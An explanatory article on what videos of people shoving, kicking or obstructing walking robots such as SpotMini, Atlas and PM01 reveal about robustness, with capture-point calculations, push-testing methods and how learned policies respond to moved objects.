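# Videos of people interfering with robots: what they show about robustness

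## One video examined: a robot, a door and a hockey stick

Companies that build walking robots and robot arms often publish videos in which a person gets in the machine's way. Someone kicks a four-legged robot in the side, knocks a box out of a robot's grippers or slides away the object it is reaching for, and the robot carries on with its task. Many viewers take such footage as evidence of robustness. Robustness is how often a robot still completes its task across a stated range of disturbances. A disturbance is any unplanned change a robot must cope with, such as a wet floor or a misplaced tool. Interference is a narrower term for a person's deliberate physical disruption of a robot or its task while the robot is working.

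Boston Dynamics, an American maker of legged robots, posted one such video, "Testing Robustness", on 20 February 2018. It shows SpotMini, an electric four-legged robot of about 30 kg with an arm on top that ends in a gripper. Eight days earlier the company had posted a video of one SpotMini opening a door and holding it for another, which drew 8.3 million views in nine days, according to *People freaked out after robot dogs opened a door* in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Journalists could not tell how much of this the robots had done by themselves. Meyer (2018) raised the question in *Boston Dynamics’ Latest Scary Robot Opens Doors for Its Friends*, and it was the first that came to mind for Crowe (2018) in *Boston Dynamics’ SpotMini Robot Fends off Human to Open Door*. The company answered part of it in a caption published with the new video.

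### What happens at the door

SpotMini reaches for the handle of a closed door, and a man with a hockey stick pushes its gripper away. The robot reaches again, turns the handle and pulls the door open, but the man pushes the door shut. The robot opens it again and heads for the threshold. The man then grabs a strap at the robot's rear and drags it backwards while its arm stays stretched towards the door and its legs scramble for grip.

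Then he lets go. The robot positions itself at the door again, grips and turns the handle, opens the door and walks through. The Independent describes the events in this order. SlashGear's *Watch Boston Dynamics' Robot Shake Off An Aggressive Human* adds that a part fell off the robot during the pull, and that on the last attempt the robot propped the door with one leg before reaching its arm around to push. Nobody interferes with that last attempt. The conflict lasts roughly 30 seconds, according to Futurism's *Boston Dynamics’s SpotMini Is Really, Really Determined to Open Doors*.

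### The caption, line by line

The caption begins by describing the video as a test of SpotMini's ability to adjust to disturbances while it opens a door and walks through. Guizzo reprinted the full caption in *Video Friday* and thanked the company for it, and Crowe called the caption candid for a firm that normally discloses little.

A person out of shot drove the robot up to the door, pointed its hand at the handle and gave a "GO" command, "both at the beginning of the video and again at 42 seconds". Driving and aiming the robot is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot's movements from a distance or from just out of shot. SpotMini therefore did not find the door itself or have to search a room for the handle.

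If the struggle took about 30 seconds, the second "GO", at the 42-second mark, probably came just after the man released the strap. Murdock likewise wrote in *SpotMini*, a Newsweek article, that the robot recovered "upon command" after the pull. Neither the timing nor Murdock's account is conclusive, but together they suggest that a person restarted SpotMini after the man had dragged it away, and that it did not resume the task by itself. How much that person did is also uncertain, because "both" in the caption may refer only to the "GO" or also to the driving and aiming. The Independent credited the robot with stepping back into position, which Boston Dynamics never claimed it did.

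On this reading, the clip shows two attempts. In the first, which began with the opening "GO", the robot got past the hockey stick and the closing door, but the man pulled it away before it got through. In the second, which began at 42 seconds, nobody was in its way and it got through. The robot may therefore not have completed the task in the same attempt in which it coped with the interference.

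The company stated that the robot worked autonomously after each "GO". The footage doesn't show whether this is true, since the person with the controller never appears. It is plausible, though, because the company's later product divides the work between user and robot in much the same way. In Boston Dynamics' *Arm Door Command*, a page for programmers, the user places the robot about a metre from the door, facing it, and marks the handle and the hinge on images from the robot's cameras. The robot then grips the handle, opens the door and walks through. Boston Dynamics' *Arm Services* describes the same procedure as semi-autonomous.

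Autonomy means operating without a person steering, and one layer of a robot can be autonomous while another is not. In the SpotMini video, the company claims autonomy for balance, walking, grasping and opening the door. A person made the higher-level choices of which door to open and where and when to start. The company had disclosed this arrangement when it launched SpotMini, writing that the robot "often uses a human for high-level guidance" (launch text reproduced in HobbySpace's *Sci-Tech video*).

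According to the caption, a camera in the hand finds the handle, and cameras on the body determine whether the door is open and guide the robot through. This is closed-loop control, in which the robot keeps measuring the situation and correcting its movement. Under open-loop control, which plays back a fixed sequence of movements, an arm that lost the handle because of the hockey stick would have gone on to the next movement and pulled without holding it.

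Some robots combine playback with feedback. The same column by Guizzo includes a University of Tokyo robot that picks up tiny bearing balls while researchers apply random disturbances to the work surface. Its industrial arm can play back a rough movement that somebody taught it, and a small add-on at the end of the arm corrects the position using camera images at 1,000 frames per second. With playback alone, the robot would miss the ball. So a robot that copes with a disturbance may still be replaying most of its movement and using feedback only where the disturbance occurs.

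According to the caption, software provides locomotion and balance and "adjusts behavior when progress gets off track". Roboticists call a program that turns sensor readings into robot movements a policy, and it is now usually a trained neural network. SpotMini probably used an older type of program in 2018. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that the company's legged robots have historically used model predictive control, in which software uses a model to predict the robot's future states and chooses the next action based on those predictions. The company later added a trained policy to the walking software of Spot, SpotMini's commercial successor.

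The same article distinguishes decisions about the path, decisions about the pattern of steps, and very fast corrections of posture and step timing that keep the robot upright. Hauling on a strap and pushing the hand off the handle test different abilities, and a robot can be good at one and very bad at the other. Hauling on the strap tests the fast corrections, while pushing the hand away tests whether the software detects that the grasp has failed and starts it again.

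Near the end of the caption, Boston Dynamics claims that the ability to tolerate and respond automatically to "disturbances like these" improves the robot's successful operation, but it gives no figure for the improvement. Digital Trends' *Whatever you do, don’t mess with Boston Dynamics’ SpotMini robot* quoted a slightly different wording, without "automatically", so the company probably edited the caption at some point. The caption ends with a note in brackets that the test does not irritate or harm the robot.

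### What the caption leaves out

Boston Dynamics did not disclose how many attempts it filmed, including any it did not publish, and it did not report any failures. Without both figures, nobody can calculate a success rate, the share of all attempts under stated conditions that succeeded. The Philadelphia Inquirer asked the company for comment on the video and got no reply. In Scientific American's *Military robot dog cannot be knocked down*, the writer had already admitted to not knowing how many hours of video lay behind a clip of a Boston Dynamics robot that predates SpotMini.

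Both videos from February 2018 show the same door and no others. The caption gives neither the door's weight nor the force needed to open it, and there is no figure for how hard the man pushed or pulled.

Such details matter because a success rate requires stated conditions. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm® Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) gives conditions of this sort for the same task, though it covers the later commercial robot, not the 2018 prototype. The door must need less than 70 newtons to push or pull open, about the weight of seven kilograms, and less than 40 newtons to hold open between 45 and 90 degrees. It can have a knob, lever, push plate or touch bar, but not a thin cross bar.

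In the same manual, the company tells people to stay three metres away from the robot while it operates and not to try to open a door that the robot is already opening. A customer who re-enacted the hockey-stick video would be breaking these rules, so the company does not sell the robot for struggling with a person over a door. But these are safety rules, and they are not evidence that the robot would fail if somebody interfered with it.

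### Four kinds of interference

The man at the door interfered with SpotMini in several ways that tested different abilities. Most interference footage fits into one or more of four categories.

| Kind of interference | What the person does | What the robot must do to carry on | In the SpotMini video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the body | Shoves, kicks or pulls the robot itself | Keep its balance and footing | The pull on the strap |
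| Knocking an object away | Strikes or takes what the robot is holding | Detect the loss, find the object and grasp it again | Absent |
| Moving the target | Shifts the thing the robot is reaching for | Keep measuring where the target is and redirect the movement | Only in so far as the handle moves with the door |
| Blocking the action | Obstructs the hand, the door or the path | Detect the lack of progress, then push harder, wait or retry | The stick against the hand; the push on the door |

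These kinds of interference partly overlap. A man who pushes a door shut blocks the robot's action but also moves the handle, and a hard enough pull on the robot's body will interrupt any task its arm is doing. The categories are still useful because success with one kind is weak evidence of success with the others. A robot that stays upright after a kick may be unable to detect that its gripper is empty, and a robot arm bolted to a table can follow a moving target without needing to balance.

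In the 2000s, this kind of footage showed a man kicking BigDog, a four-legged pack robot. Boston Dynamics later introduced the original Spot with a similar kick, described in Discover's *This New Four-Legged Robot Is Basically Invincible*. The company's humanoid Atlas appeared in such footage in 2016 and 2025, by which time these videos had spread to other companies that build humanoid robots.

### Three claims a viewer may draw

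At a minimum, the SpotMini video shows that a robot's hand once returned to a door handle after a man had pushed it off, and that the robot stayed on its feet on a slick floor while he hauled at it. The footage supports this well if we accept the company's account of who was steering and when. The feat was not trivial, since doors, as Crowe recalled, had been a notorious obstacle for the humanoid robots at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the American military's research agency.

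The video does not show that SpotMini would nearly always get through the same door with the same man interfering. One clip cannot establish a success rate, because a robot that succeeds in one take out of ten can produce the same footage as a robot that succeeds in every take. For walking, Boston Dynamics reports an average of hundreds of hours between falls, and it runs a fleet of test robots for more than 2,000 hours a week on stairs, on various floors and in simulated weather. It published nothing comparable for SpotMini and the door.

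The boldest conclusion is that the robot would do the same elsewhere, with other doors, floors and people. Some coverage drew that conclusion. In *The Day Humans Taught Robots to Fight Back*, Ghose moved from the man with the stick to how small children behave in homes, and suggested that the caption hinted at that sort of challenge. The caption mentions neither children nor homes, and seven years later the Boston Dynamics manual for the commercial robot with an arm prohibited home use. Crowe was more careful. He noticed that the robots in the videos of the time never opened doors with round knobs, and he reported that Rodney Brooks, the founder of iRobot, doubted such demonstrations would work as well outside the company's lab.

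Spot did later open a door with a round knob, in one of the videos Boston Dynamics released when it put the robot's arm on sale in 2021. According to The Robot Report, an operator first pointed the robot at the door and indicated which side the hinge was on. Viewers in 2018 could not have learned that Spot would manage a knob from footage of a different handle. What follows examines whether one success shows that a robot would succeed reliably or in other places.

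## What a shove tests

The man who hauled on the strap in the SpotMini video was testing the robot's balance. About ten years earlier, another man had tested BigDog's balance by kicking it, and the robot staggered but stayed up. Boston Dynamics developed the petrol-powered BigDog with funding from DARPA. *Boston Dynamics* (Simpson, 2008) reported its release in March 2008.

*BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot*, by Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues, describes how the robot kept its balance. BigDog had about 50 sensors, which measured the tilt and acceleration of its body and the movement and force at each joint. The onboard computer used these readings to estimate how fast the body was moving sideways, and it kept the robot balanced partly by choosing where to put the feet. A kick from the left sends the body to the right, so the next feet have to land further to the right. The software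 can make this adjustment without recognizing the kick, because a kick, a slippery patch and a loose rock all appear in the readings as unexpected speed or tilt.

The method came from work on laboratory robots in the 1980s and 1990s, and a photograph in the same paper shows a researcher pushing a one-legged machine while it hops on the spot. People were therefore shoving robots as an experiment long before companies did it for an audience. Raibert and colleagues also acknowledged that they expected BigDog to fall over in the field and that it could not yet get up by itself. Their initial target was an average of 20 hours between failures.

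### How a two-legged robot stays up

Humanoids have less support under them than four-legged robots, and they need several responses to a push. If somebody shoves one lightly from behind, its ankle motors press the toes down. This moves the centre of pressure, the point under the feet where the ground's upward force effectively acts, towards the toes and slows the fall. Once that point reaches the front edge of the feet, the ankles can do no more.

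To withstand a harder shove, the robot has to use its hips and arms. Bending forward quickly at the hips, or circling the arms forward, makes the feet push forward against the ground, and the ground pushes the robot back. This helps only briefly because the joints soon reach their limits, and then the robot has to take one or more steps. *Omnidirectional Humanoid Balance Control* (Yin and van de Panne, 2006) tested all of these responses on a simulated humanoid, with pushes of different sizes from any direction. If a wall is within reach, the robot can also brace a hand against it. A physical robot did this in *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026), and on average it took its hand away about a third of a second after detecting the push.

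Engineers used to write such responses by hand, and some still do. Missura (2020), in *Capture Steps*, used a hand-built stepping controller on a real humanoid and claimed one of the strongest push recoveries of any such robot to date. Engineers now more commonly train a policy in simulation. Thousands of simulated robots walk at once while software shoves them at random times and from random directions, and the training rewards actions that keep them upright and on course. Engineers then copy the policy to the real robot.

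A policy trained with reinforcement learning can respond to a shove much like the older designs. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) describes a policy for a simulated Unitree H1-2, a Chinese humanoid, trained with a reward that included classical balance rules. As the pushes grew stronger, the robot made larger corrections, and at 300 newtons or more it braced itself with its hands before standing up straight again.

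A policy's training coverage is the range of situations it met in training, including recoveries from disturbances. If a policy was trained with random shoves, a kick to the body in a video resembles disturbances it has already met, and may well be weaker than the worst of them. Training with shoves gives the policy no practice in finding a dropped box.

### How far the foot has to go

How hard a short shove is depends on its force and on how long it lasts. Engineers multiply the two to get the impulse, in newton-seconds (N·s). A hand pushing with 100 newtons for a fifth of a second delivers 20 N·s, and so does a kick of 400 newtons that lasts a twentieth of a second. The kick looks far more violent on film, but both change the robot's speed by the same amount, which is the impulse divided by the robot's mass:

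v = impulse / mass

To work out what the robot must do about this speed, engineers often treat it as an upside-down pendulum, with all its mass at one point, the centre of mass, on top of a weightless leg. If that point is ahead of the foot, gravity pulls it further ahead. If it is behind the foot and moving forwards, gravity slows it down. Should the foot land too close, the mass rolls over it and keeps falling forwards, and should it land too far ahead, the mass stops short and falls back. At exactly one distance the mass comes to rest directly above the foot:

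distance ahead of the centre of mass = v × √(z/g)

Here z is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². This spot is the capture point, the subject of *Capture point* (2006), a paper from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and the Honda Research Institute. The robot can stop without stepping if the capture point lies under its feet. Otherwise it usually has to step, unless it can use its trunk, arms or hands to keep its balance.

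The table applies the formula to an adult-sized robot and a small one. The last column shows where the capture point will be 0.3 seconds after the shove, measured from the centre of mass's starting position, if the centre of pressure stays directly below that position.

| Mass | Height of centre of mass | Impulse | Speed gained | Capture point at once | Capture point after 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
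| 80 kg | 0.9 m | 20 N·s | 0.25 m/s | 7.6 cm | 20 cm |
| 80 kg | 0.9 m | 40 N·s | 0.50 m/s | 15 cm | 41 cm |
| 35 kg | 0.65 m | 20 N·s | 0.57 m/s | 15 cm | 47 cm |

If the adult-sized robot's toes reach 12 cm ahead of its centre of mass, it can absorb a 20 N·s shove with its ankles, but a 40 N·s shove usually forces it to step. The small robot has to step at 20 N·s, and its feet are probably shorter too.

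The last column is there because a leg takes time to swing, and the capture point keeps moving away in the meantime. Pressing the toes down slows it, so the ankles still matter when a step is unavoidable. If the adult-sized robot moves its centre of pressure 12 cm forward immediately after a 40 N·s shove, its capture point will be about 20 cm ahead after 0.3 seconds instead of 41 cm.

These figures are illustrative. The model leaves out the weight of the legs, trunk rotation and foot slip, and it treats the shove as instantaneous. Even so, Schuller (2026) lists the simplified pendulum and the capture point among the methods that have worked for walking robots.

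### Two clips from 2026

In early 2026, the Chinese robot maker EngineAI released footage of someone pushing and kicking its small humanoid PM01 while it danced. Fox News wrote that the robot recovered its rhythm within seconds, and eWeek's *This Chinese Humanoid Robot Gets Pushed, Kicked, and Still Keeps Dancing* (2026) said much the same. None of the coverage gives the force of the pushes, how long they lasted or exactly where they landed.

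The coverage leaves it unclear whether PM01 fell. *China’s compact humanoid robot demonstrates human-like balance* (Ngo, 2026) opens with the robot getting up from the ground seconds after the pushes and kicks. According to eWeek, the robot did not fall over completely, and it got up from its back in a separate sequence. The difference would matter to a warehouse operator, because staying upright and getting up after a fall are separate abilities.

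Several of these articles credit PM01's small size. Ngo and eWeek both cite experts, via Interesting Engineering, who say that a lower centre of mass makes a short humanoid less likely to tip. In the pendulum model, a lower centre of mass does bring the capture point closer for a given speed, but a lighter robot gains more speed from the same shove, so the small robot in the table ends up worse off than the big one.

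PM01's mass is uncertain. Ngo gives about 40 kg, while Fox News's comparison with a larger EngineAI robot implies about 32 kg. A 20 N·s push would give the robot a speed of 0.5 m/s if it weighs 40 kg, or about 0.63 m/s if it weighs 32 kg.

The second clip comes with even less information. It appeared on social media on 19 November 2026 and was described by the Italian news site Virgilio. In a showroom in Suzhou, in eastern China, a man throws himself at a black-and-white humanoid in front of several spectators and shoves it repeatedly. He then kicks it hard enough to knock it visibly off balance, and the robot quickly returns to an upright position. According to Virgilio, the video doesn't identify the model or give the technical parameters of the test. Virgilio reports only that the robot did not stay down, so it is unclear whether it touched the ground.

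A careful viewer can partly work out the missing numbers. With a steady camera and an object of known size in view, one can estimate the impulse by measuring how fast the robot's body moves just after the contact and multiplying that speed by its mass. The estimate is rough because the feet grip the floor and the robot starts reacting at once. For PM01, uncertainty about the mass alone makes the estimate vary by about a quarter. The Suzhou robot's mass is unknown, so a viewer could estimate its speed but not the impulse.

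Even knowing the impulse of each shove would not be enough to judge which of the two robots has the better balance, because the place, duration and direction of the shove also matter. A shove at shoulder height tips the trunk, and an off-centre one twists it. The controller has time to respond during a slow push, but a kick of the same impulse is over before the robot can do much. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports more than 300 pushes from all around the body of Bolt, a small two-legged robot. Bolt generally withstood larger impulses from the back and sides than from the front, so filming only pushes from behind would make such a robot look better than it is.

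### How testers measure a push

Researchers who publish an impulse usually have to estimate or simulate it. Simulation makes this easy, because software applies an exact force for an exact time. In *Bracing for Impact* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a simulated humanoid recovered from pushes of up to 100 newtons for 0.2 seconds, or 20 N·s, while walking and bracing its arms against walls. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tested a simulated Unitree G1, which weighs 35 kg and stands 1.27 m tall, with 0.1-second pushes to the torso from eight directions. The G1 recovered every time at up to 100 newtons, or 10 N·s, and sometimes fell at 250 to 300 newtons.

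Pushes are harder to measure on a real robot. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* compares its hardware pushes by how quickly the capture point moved away at the moment of the push, because the researchers could not measure them directly. It also lists maximum sustainable impulses of 15.6 to 42.3 N·s.

*Booster Lab* (2026) estimates that a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m delivered up to about 50 N·s to a real humanoid running a learned policy, which is beyond the top of this range. The ball would have almost exactly that much momentum after falling the full 1.3 m, so the estimate seems to assume that it transferred all of it to the robot. That impulse would immediately move the capture point of the 35 kg robot in the table 37 cm away, far outside its feet. If the estimate is right, the robot performed well.

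Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) ran the most careful hardware test, described in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*. They complained that for decades researchers had tested legged robots by pushing them by hand, kicking them, dragging them on ropes and poking them with hockey sticks. They called these methods "barely a solid test of the robots’ true capabilities" because nobody can repeat them exactly.

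Researchers tested the humanoid robot Digit with a machine from crash and helmet research, a 6.4 kg ram driven by compressed air, whose speed they could set to within 0.1 m/s. The ram struck Digit from the front, 99 cm above the floor, while the robot walked on the spot. Foam protected the robot, and a loose line to an overhead rail kept it from hitting the floor. The researchers tested three controllers on the same robot, raising the air pressure step by step and stopping after two falls in a row.

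Weng and colleagues argue for rating a hit by the ram's momentum rather than its force. The force depends on how long the contact lasts, which depends partly on the robot. If a controller lets the body give way, the same hit lasts longer and the force is lower. The ram's momentum before contact depends only on the ram. It is measured in kg·m/s, which is the same unit as the newton-second.

The best-rated controller was hand-built, with a stepping rule based on Raibert's work. It withstood 26.4 kg·m/s, about the average for a straight punch by an Olympic boxer. It did better than a partly learned controller, but 36 hits in all are too few to show that hand-built controllers are better in general.

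In these tests, the partly learned controller survived a hit at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s, a difference far too small to explain the fall. The third controller, an older version of the one supplied by Digit's manufacturer, fell at 3.89 m/s but survived 4.23 m/s. Given the ram's mass, the harder hit carried about 27 kg·m/s of momentum, slightly more than the best controller's figure. The position of the feet at contact may explain some of this, because the researchers did not control which phase of its step the robot was in. Near its limit, a robot can survive one kick and fall to a softer one, and a company can publish only the video of the first. A single success is better evidence of robustness when the impulse is well below the limit.

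RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, includes a contest in withstanding shoves. Under the RoboCup (2024) rules for adult-sized humanoids, a padded bottle of sand swings on a rope into a robot walking on the spot. The bottle weighs 3 kg at first, and a team that succeeds can move up to 5 or 10 kg. The team declares beforehand how far back the bottle will start. Each trial has three pushes: one from the front, one from the back and a third from either direction. For full success, the robot must return to a steady walk after all three. With the longest rope and the largest permitted swing, the 3 kg bottle carries about 11 N·s of momentum and the 10 kg bottle about 36 N·s.

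The score allows for the size of the robot:

M = √(H/h) × (bottle mass / robot mass) × (height of impact / h)

H is the height through which the bottle falls, and h is the height of the robot's centre of mass. In the pendulum model, if the bottle strikes level with the centre of mass and gives up all its momentum, M is proportional to the capture-point distance divided by h. A small robot and a large one with the same score have therefore coped with equally difficult shoves for their size. The contest is limited because it includes no pushes from the side and relies on a referee to judge by eye whether the walk is steady. The humanoid league has since merged with another into the Humanoid Soccer League, which RoboCup first held in 2026.

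Robot buyers have no standard test of how well a legged robot withstands a shove. ASTM, the American standards body, lists no active standards and one proposal under its *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems*. That proposal, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), has Weng as its technical contact and was still a work item in early 2026. ASTM (2023) says it aims to measure whether a legged robot walks without falling over.

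ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces that restrict public access, so it would not apply to a showroom full of spectators.

China approved work on its first national humanoid standards in 2025. *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) lists motion control among their subjects, and a push test would fit there if the drafters want one. In February 2026, a committee of the Chinese industry ministry issued a framework for humanoid standards. Chen's *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉* lists its six parts, which range from basic terms and components to applications and safety, and none is specific to balance.

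### Balance and the task

If a robot stays upright after a shove, that is good evidence that it can balance against that impulse, from that direction and in that stance, but little evidence about how well it does its task. Balance usually runs as a separate layer of software, whoever or whatever decides what the robot should do. BigDog already worked this way. A person set its course and speed by radio, and the onboard computer moved the legs and supplied what Raibert and colleagues called "reflex responses to external disturbances". A person can also teleoperate a humanoid's arms while its legs balance by themselves, so a viewer can't tell from the robot's recovery after a kick who is moving its hands. Balance and task are harder to separate if a single policy controls the whole body, but even then the shove would have to come during a task to be much evidence about the task.

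Recovering from a shove can also spoil the task. If a robot steps 20 or 40 cm to stay upright, its hands have moved relative to the table, and if it swung its arms, it may have dropped what it was holding. It then has to find the object and aim again. PM01 went back to dancing, which needs no object, and Digit was only walking on the spot when the ram hit it. SpotMini had a task, but a person probably had to restart it after the pull on the strap.

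## What knocking away a box or moving a target tests

A robot that stays upright after a shove may still drop what it was carrying. Boston Dynamics filmed both problems in "Atlas, The Next Generation", a February 2016 video introducing a lighter version of its humanoid. In the video, Atlas is lifting boxes of about 4.5 kg onto a shelf when a man with a hockey stick interferes. According to Science Space Robots' *New Atlas Robot Pushed, Prodded and Teased in Boston Dynamics Tests* (2016), he knocks a box out of the robot's hands and pushes the robot backwards with the stick. When Atlas tries to pick up the box, he slides it just out of reach and keeps doing so as the robot follows. Atlas picks up the box once he leaves it alone.

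Losing the box barely affects the robot's balance. If this 82 kg Atlas held the 4.5 kg box 40 cm in front of its own centre of mass, losing it would shift the combined centre of mass back by only about 2 cm (4.5 × 40 / 86.5). A robot can still fall after losing a box, though. Digital Trends' *This Boston Dynamics robot is way smarter than its shelf-stacking fail suggests* describes a clip that Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, showed a TED audience, in which Atlas drops a box, stumbles backwards, pulls over a trolley and collapses.

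The harder part is finding the box again, whether it has fallen or slid away.

### How Atlas found the box

Meyer (2016), in *Watch Google’s Next-Gen Humanoid Robot Behave Alarmingly Like a Human*, was struck by how much the new robot behaved like a person. A person would find the box by recognizing it, but Boston Dynamics disclosed little about how Atlas found it. The video's caption, copied in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Atlas, The Next Generation*, lists a laser scanner and stereo cameras in the head, which help the robot avoid obstacles, assess the terrain, navigate and "manipulate objects". The version Ackerman (2016) quoted when the video came out doesn't include "manipulate objects", so the company probably added those words later. Neither version mentions markers on the boxes or a person at the controls. Ackerman thought some of the box lifting looked autonomous, but he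 wasn't sure.

Discover noticed QR codes on the boxes and doors and wrote that Atlas "appeared to" work by reading them. That was the magazine's own observation, and the company did not confirm it in the caption. If Discover was right, the codes made the robot's task much easier. Software can find a printed square with a known pattern far more easily than a plain brown box, and it can work out the distance from the square's apparent size:

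width in the image = focal length × real width / distance

For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10 cm marker is 50 pixels wide at two metres and 100 pixels wide at one metre, so its size in the image gives its distance. The positions of its four corners also give its tilt, and hence the direction the box is facing. The robot can then calculate where to put its hands without recognizing the box itself.

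Visible codes don't prove that a robot relies on them, however. According to The Robot Report, Boston Dynamics said the codes in a later video of SpotMini walking a route by itself were there only to measure performance. In the 2016 footage, Atlas may therefore have followed the box either by labels engineers had put on it or by its shape. Following it by shape would have been a greater achievement in 2016, and the result would be more useful to a warehouse operator who handles unlabelled goods.

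Raibert edited most of the company's videos himself for years, and he preferred to leave out explanations. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert*, he says that if viewers can't see the achievement, it is the wrong thing to show. This approach works well for balance, which anyone can see, but badly for perception, because viewers can't see which sensor readings the software used.

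He also defends the interference because it shows viewers "the scope of the solution". In his view, a solution is too narrow if it fails at the first variation in the task or the surroundings. The hockey stick test does rule out one very narrow solution, open-loop control, because Atlas would then have bent down over the bare floor where the box used to be. The robot was therefore using closed-loop control, with or without markers.

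More recently, Boston Dynamics has moved towards robots that recognize the objects themselves. The Boston Dynamics account of Atlas's vision system describes software that identifies objects in camera images and marks their outlines and key points. If Atlas fails to insert a part and drops it, the robot can search for the part and pick it up from the ground. In one clip, an engineer drops an engine cover, and Atlas looks around, finds it and puts it where it belongs. But Scott Kuindersma, who leads robotics research at the company, said of this clip that "the search behavior is manually triggered", a remark reprinted by Tomorrow's World Today. The clip is therefore evidence that Atlas could find the cover, but not that it could detect that something had fallen.

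### From camera images to movement

On 20 August 2025, Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute released a video of the newer, all-electric Atlas unpacking parts of Spot robots. Atlas takes legs from a cart, folds them and puts them on a shelf. It pulls out a bin on the bottom shelf and fills it with face plates, then turns round and moves the remaining parts from a blue bin to a wheeled tub. While it works, researchers close the lid of a box and slide the box across the floor (Toyota Research Institute, 2025).

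A trained policy chose the movements. The partners call it a large behavior model, meaning a neural network that has learned many tasks from recorded demonstrations. Boston Dynamics published a technical blog post with the video, which makes it possible to follow one cycle of the policy:

1. The network receives images from cameras in the robot's head, which arrive 30 times a second, together with readings of the robot's own posture and a written instruction. It uses a short history of these observations, not only the latest.
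2. It generates an action chunk, a run of 48 future actions that covers 1.6 seconds. Each action specifies positions for the hands, feet, torso, neck and grippers.
3. The robot generally carries out 24 of these actions, which takes 0.8 seconds.
4. The network then predicts a new chunk from newer observations, which replaces the rest of the old one.

The network generates a chunk by starting with random numbers and gradually turning them into a plausible movement. It learns to do this by a method called flow matching. In training, software takes a demonstrated chunk and mixes it with random noise:

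mixture = (1 − s) × noise + s × demonstration

Here s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict the demonstration minus the noise, which is the direction in which the mixture has to change. On the robot, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in small steps until s reaches 1.

This method is useful because there is often more than one good way to do something. If half the demonstrators reached round the left side of a post and half round the right, a network that learned the average of their movements would steer the hand into the post. A network that starts from random noise can produce a path round one side or the other.

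### A box moved at the wrong moment

Suppose a researcher slides the box just after the cameras have taken the images for a new chunk. Those images show the box in its old place, so all 24 actions aim there. Atlas keeps reaching for that spot for the next 0.8 seconds, and if its hands were already close, they may shut on nothing. It can't correct its movement until the network has processed the next set of images, so the delay is 0.8 seconds plus computing time, which Boston Dynamics does not give.

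If the researcher slides the box just before the cameras take new images, the robot responds after little more than the computing time. The robot can therefore seem quick in one take and slow in another, even when the interference is the same. If the interference comes at a random moment, the robot waits for new images, on average, for half the time that the 24 actions take.

That time can change. Each action comes with a time at which the robot should carry it out, so engineers can make Atlas work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Boston Dynamics found that speeding it up by 1.5 to 2 times generally did not significantly affect performance. The table shows how this changes the wait, excluding computing time. The last column assumes a box sliding at a steady 0.5 m/s.

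| Speed of execution | Time for 24 actions | Average wait for new images | Distance the box slides in the longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.80 s | 0.40 s | 40 cm |
| 1.5 times | 0.53 s | 0.27 s | 27 cm |
| 2 times | 0.40 s | 0.20 s | 20 cm |

Speeding up the robot shortens the wait, but the hand still goes just as far towards the old position before it turns, because the 24 actions describe the same path at any speed.

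Engineers could also have the robot predict again after every action, but they usually don't, because computing takes time and successive predictions may not agree. A network that chose the left side of the post a moment ago might now choose the right, and the hand would waver between them. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Feng, Du and colleagues, 2023), on which the Atlas policy builds, compared chunks of different lengths. Carrying out eight actions before predicting again worked best in most tests. Longer chunks made the robot slow to react, and shorter ones made its movements less consistent.

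### Why Atlas does not fall over in the meantime

A delay of 0.8 seconds would be far too long for keeping balance. In the pendulum model used above for shoves, a push of 20 N·s puts the capture point of an adult-sized robot 7.6 cm ahead of its centre of mass. If the robot doesn't correct its posture, that distance grows about 14-fold in 0.8 seconds, to more than a metre, which is too far to reach in a single step.

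Atlas therefore needs a faster layer of control underneath the policy, which the blog post describes. The policy sends its commands through the same interface as the teleoperation system, which Boston Dynamics built on model predictive control, the long-standing method behind its legged robots. The policy sets where the hands and feet should go, and the controller computes how to move them there without a fall. In earlier work with Atlas, such a controller could also shift the robot's weight back before a heavy lift and use the inertia of a held object to improve balance when the lift went wrong, according to Equipment World's *Watch "Atlas" the Humanoid Fetch Tools for Worker on Scaffold*.

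The press release gives a different impression. Toyota Research Institute states there that a single model has "direct control of the entire robot", and contrasts this with humanoids that separate walking and balance from the control of the arms. The two accounts are compatible if "direct control" means that one network chooses the positions of the feet as well as the hands. The network does not keep Atlas upright by itself. If Atlas stays on its feet when a researcher bumps into it, that is mostly due to the controller, whereas turning towards a box that has moved is mostly due to the network.

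### Recoveries that the team demonstrated

Boston Dynamics wanted the policy to react sensibly when a part fell on the ground or the lid of the bin closed, but the company writes in its blog post that "the initial versions of our policies didn’t have these capabilities". The team then demonstrated how to recover from such disturbances and retrained the network, without changing the algorithm.

To record demonstrations, an operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and Atlas copies the movements of the operator's hands, chest and feet. A demonstration of a recovery could start with the lid already shut. The operator opens it and carries on, while software stores the camera images and the operator's movements. After training on enough of these recordings, the network tends to produce lid-opening movements when the images show a closed lid.

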